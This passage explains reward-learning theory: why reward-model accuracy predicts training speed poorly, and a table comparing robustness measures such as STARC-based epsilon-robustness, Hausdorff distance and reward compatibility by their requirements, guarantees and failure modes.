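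Accuracy is also a poor guide to how fast training improves behaviour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, the more accurate reward model can lead to much slower improvement than the less accurate one, even when the gap in accuracy is large. This can happen because the more accurate model's scores may vary less.

### The guarantee and price of each measure

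| Measure | What the user needs | What a good result guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robustness under STARC for all reward functions | A complete model of the agent's behaviour | A limit on the loss from choosing between any two policies | The limit may be weak if the environment's constants are large |
| ε-robustness on a restricted set | Also a set that contains the true reward function, and a learner that stays within it | The same limit | Any error if the true reward function is outside the set |
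| ε-robustness with probability 1 − δ | Also the probability that the true reward function is in the set | The same limit with that probability | Any error in the remaining cases |
| Hausdorff distance between feasible sets | An optimal demonstrator, and data from every state | Some reward function in the estimated set is close to the true one | The learner may choose a different one |
| Reward compatibility | Demonstrations, and exploration or a known environment | The demonstrator loses little under this reward function | Another policy may look better and be much worse |
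| Average training error | True reward labels | Low regret if the error is small enough for the coverage of the data | Large errors on rare steps |

Compatibility is the only one of these measures that a user can estimate for a particular reward function with no information about the true rewards beyond the demonstrations, so it is useful for rejecting reward functions that explain the demonstrations badly. To choose among the rest, the user needs other evidence, such as demonstrations in different environments or comparisons between options that the demonstrator didn't take.
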